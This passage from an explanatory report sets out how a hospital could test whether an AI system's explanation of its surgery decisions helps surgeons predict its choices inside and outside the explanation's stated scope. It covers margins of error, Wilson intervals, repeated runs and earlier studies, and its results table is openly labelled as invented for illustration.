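People can't forget a prediction they have already made, so one group of surgeons should make predictions with the explanation and a different group without it. In the group with the explanation, some could read "too frail" and others "too frail for this planned operation", to test whether stating the scope prevents mistakes. These surgeons should also be able to mark a case as not covered by the explanation, but still give their best guess.

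Finally, the hospital counts the predictions that the explanation corrected and those that it spoiled, meaning that the observer was right without it and wrong with it. These invented results show why both counts matter:

| Test cases (100 in each group) | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Corrected | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the scope | 70 | 88 | 21 | 3 |
| Just outside | 68 | 70 | 12 | 10 |
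| Far outside | 66 | 55 | 4 | 15 |

Just outside the scope, the explanation raises accuracy by only 2 points. The last column shows that it misled observers in ten cases, so the small gain can't be put down to observers sensibly ignoring it in nearly every case. On the weaker reading of the requirement, only the first row counts towards whether the explanation passes. The stronger reading also counts the other two rows, whose spoiled predictions show that people are using the explanation where it doesn't hold.

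### How many cases and repeats

The usual margin of error for a percentage, at 95% confidence, is

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the observed share and n is the number of independent cases. If observers are right about 90 of 100 cases, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or about 6 percentage points. Their true accuracy is therefore probably between 84% and 96%. Halving the margin to 3 points would take about 400 cases.

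The same formula applies to repeated runs of one record. If the system refuses a patient in 15 of 30 runs, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 18 points, so the true refusal rate could be from 32% to 68%. If the hospital runs two versions of a record 30 times each and both rates are near one half, the margin for the difference is about 25 points. Thirty runs are enough to detect the large effects that CHIVE looked for, but not to show that a change had no effect.

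With small samples, this formula produces intervals that contain the true value slightly less often than they should. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of evaluations with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends Wilson intervals, which common statistical software can calculate, or Bayesian intervals. For 90 correct predictions out of 100, the Wilson interval is 83% to 94%.

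The difference matters most when every prediction is right. For five correct predictions out of five, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, which wrongly implies that the explanation can never fail. The Wilson interval runs from 57% to 100%. Even with 100 correct predictions out of 100, the error rate could still be nearly 4%. To rule out an error rate above one in a thousand, the hospital would need almost 4,000 cases without a mistake.

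Running the same cases repeatedly is no substitute for testing more cases. If the hospital runs 100 records 30 times each, it has 3,000 answers but still only 100 patients. Treating the answers as independent would shrink the margin of error from 6 points to about 1 without adding any evidence about other patients. Twenty edited versions of one patient's record aren't independent either. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction for such clusters also gave unreliable intervals in small samples, and they recommend Bayesian methods instead.

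Finding where accuracy falls takes more cases than measuring it in one group. If observers are right about 90% of cases inside the explanation's scope and 80% just outside it, with 100 cases in each group, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of nearly 10 points. A fall from 90% to 85% would be too small to detect reliably even with over 300 cases in each group. A hospital with a few hundred test cases can therefore tell only roughly where an explanation stops working.

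Using the same cases for both sets of predictions keeps differences in case difficulty from affecting the comparison. In the invented results, the explanation raised accuracy inside the scope by 18 points. The margin of error on that increase is about 9 points if the hospital compares the predictions case by case, and about 11 if it treats them as two unrelated samples.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends comparing results item by item, and its accompanying software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo warns that a biased language model judge can make results appear to differ when they don't, even if it agrees well with people overall. This applies if the hospital's system writes free text and a language model judges whether that text recommends surgery. In that case, doctors should label some of the answers themselves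 so that the hospital can estimate the judge's bias and correct for it.

### Which parts researchers have already done

Mayne and colleagues have done the most of this testing on language models. They measured predictions with and without explanations, tested cases at several distances, repeated their runs and counted misleading explanations. But these were mostly separate analyses. The explanations had no stated scope, all the predictors were language models, and the results by distance don't separate predictions that the explanation corrected from those it made wrong. Mayne and colleagues also caution that an average score may not give enough assurance where safety is critical.

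Other studies supply some of the missing parts. Karvonen and colleagues fixed their questions in advance and repeated every prompt. Pres and colleagues tested a model's stated rules on cases where they applied and cases where they didn't, though the rules covered whole categories of request. Ribeiro and colleagues gave students explanations with an explicit scope, but didn't test language models that explained themselves.

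John-Mathews came closest to measuring how people misuse an explanation outside its scope, but used a simple algorithm and didn't separate wrong answers from "I don't know".

None of these studies gave people a language model's explanation with a stated scope and then counted their wrong predictions for cases at several distances outside that scope. A hospital therefore can't learn from them whether adding "for this planned operation" to the frailty explanation would stop a surgeon from applying it to the patient with the gunshot wound.
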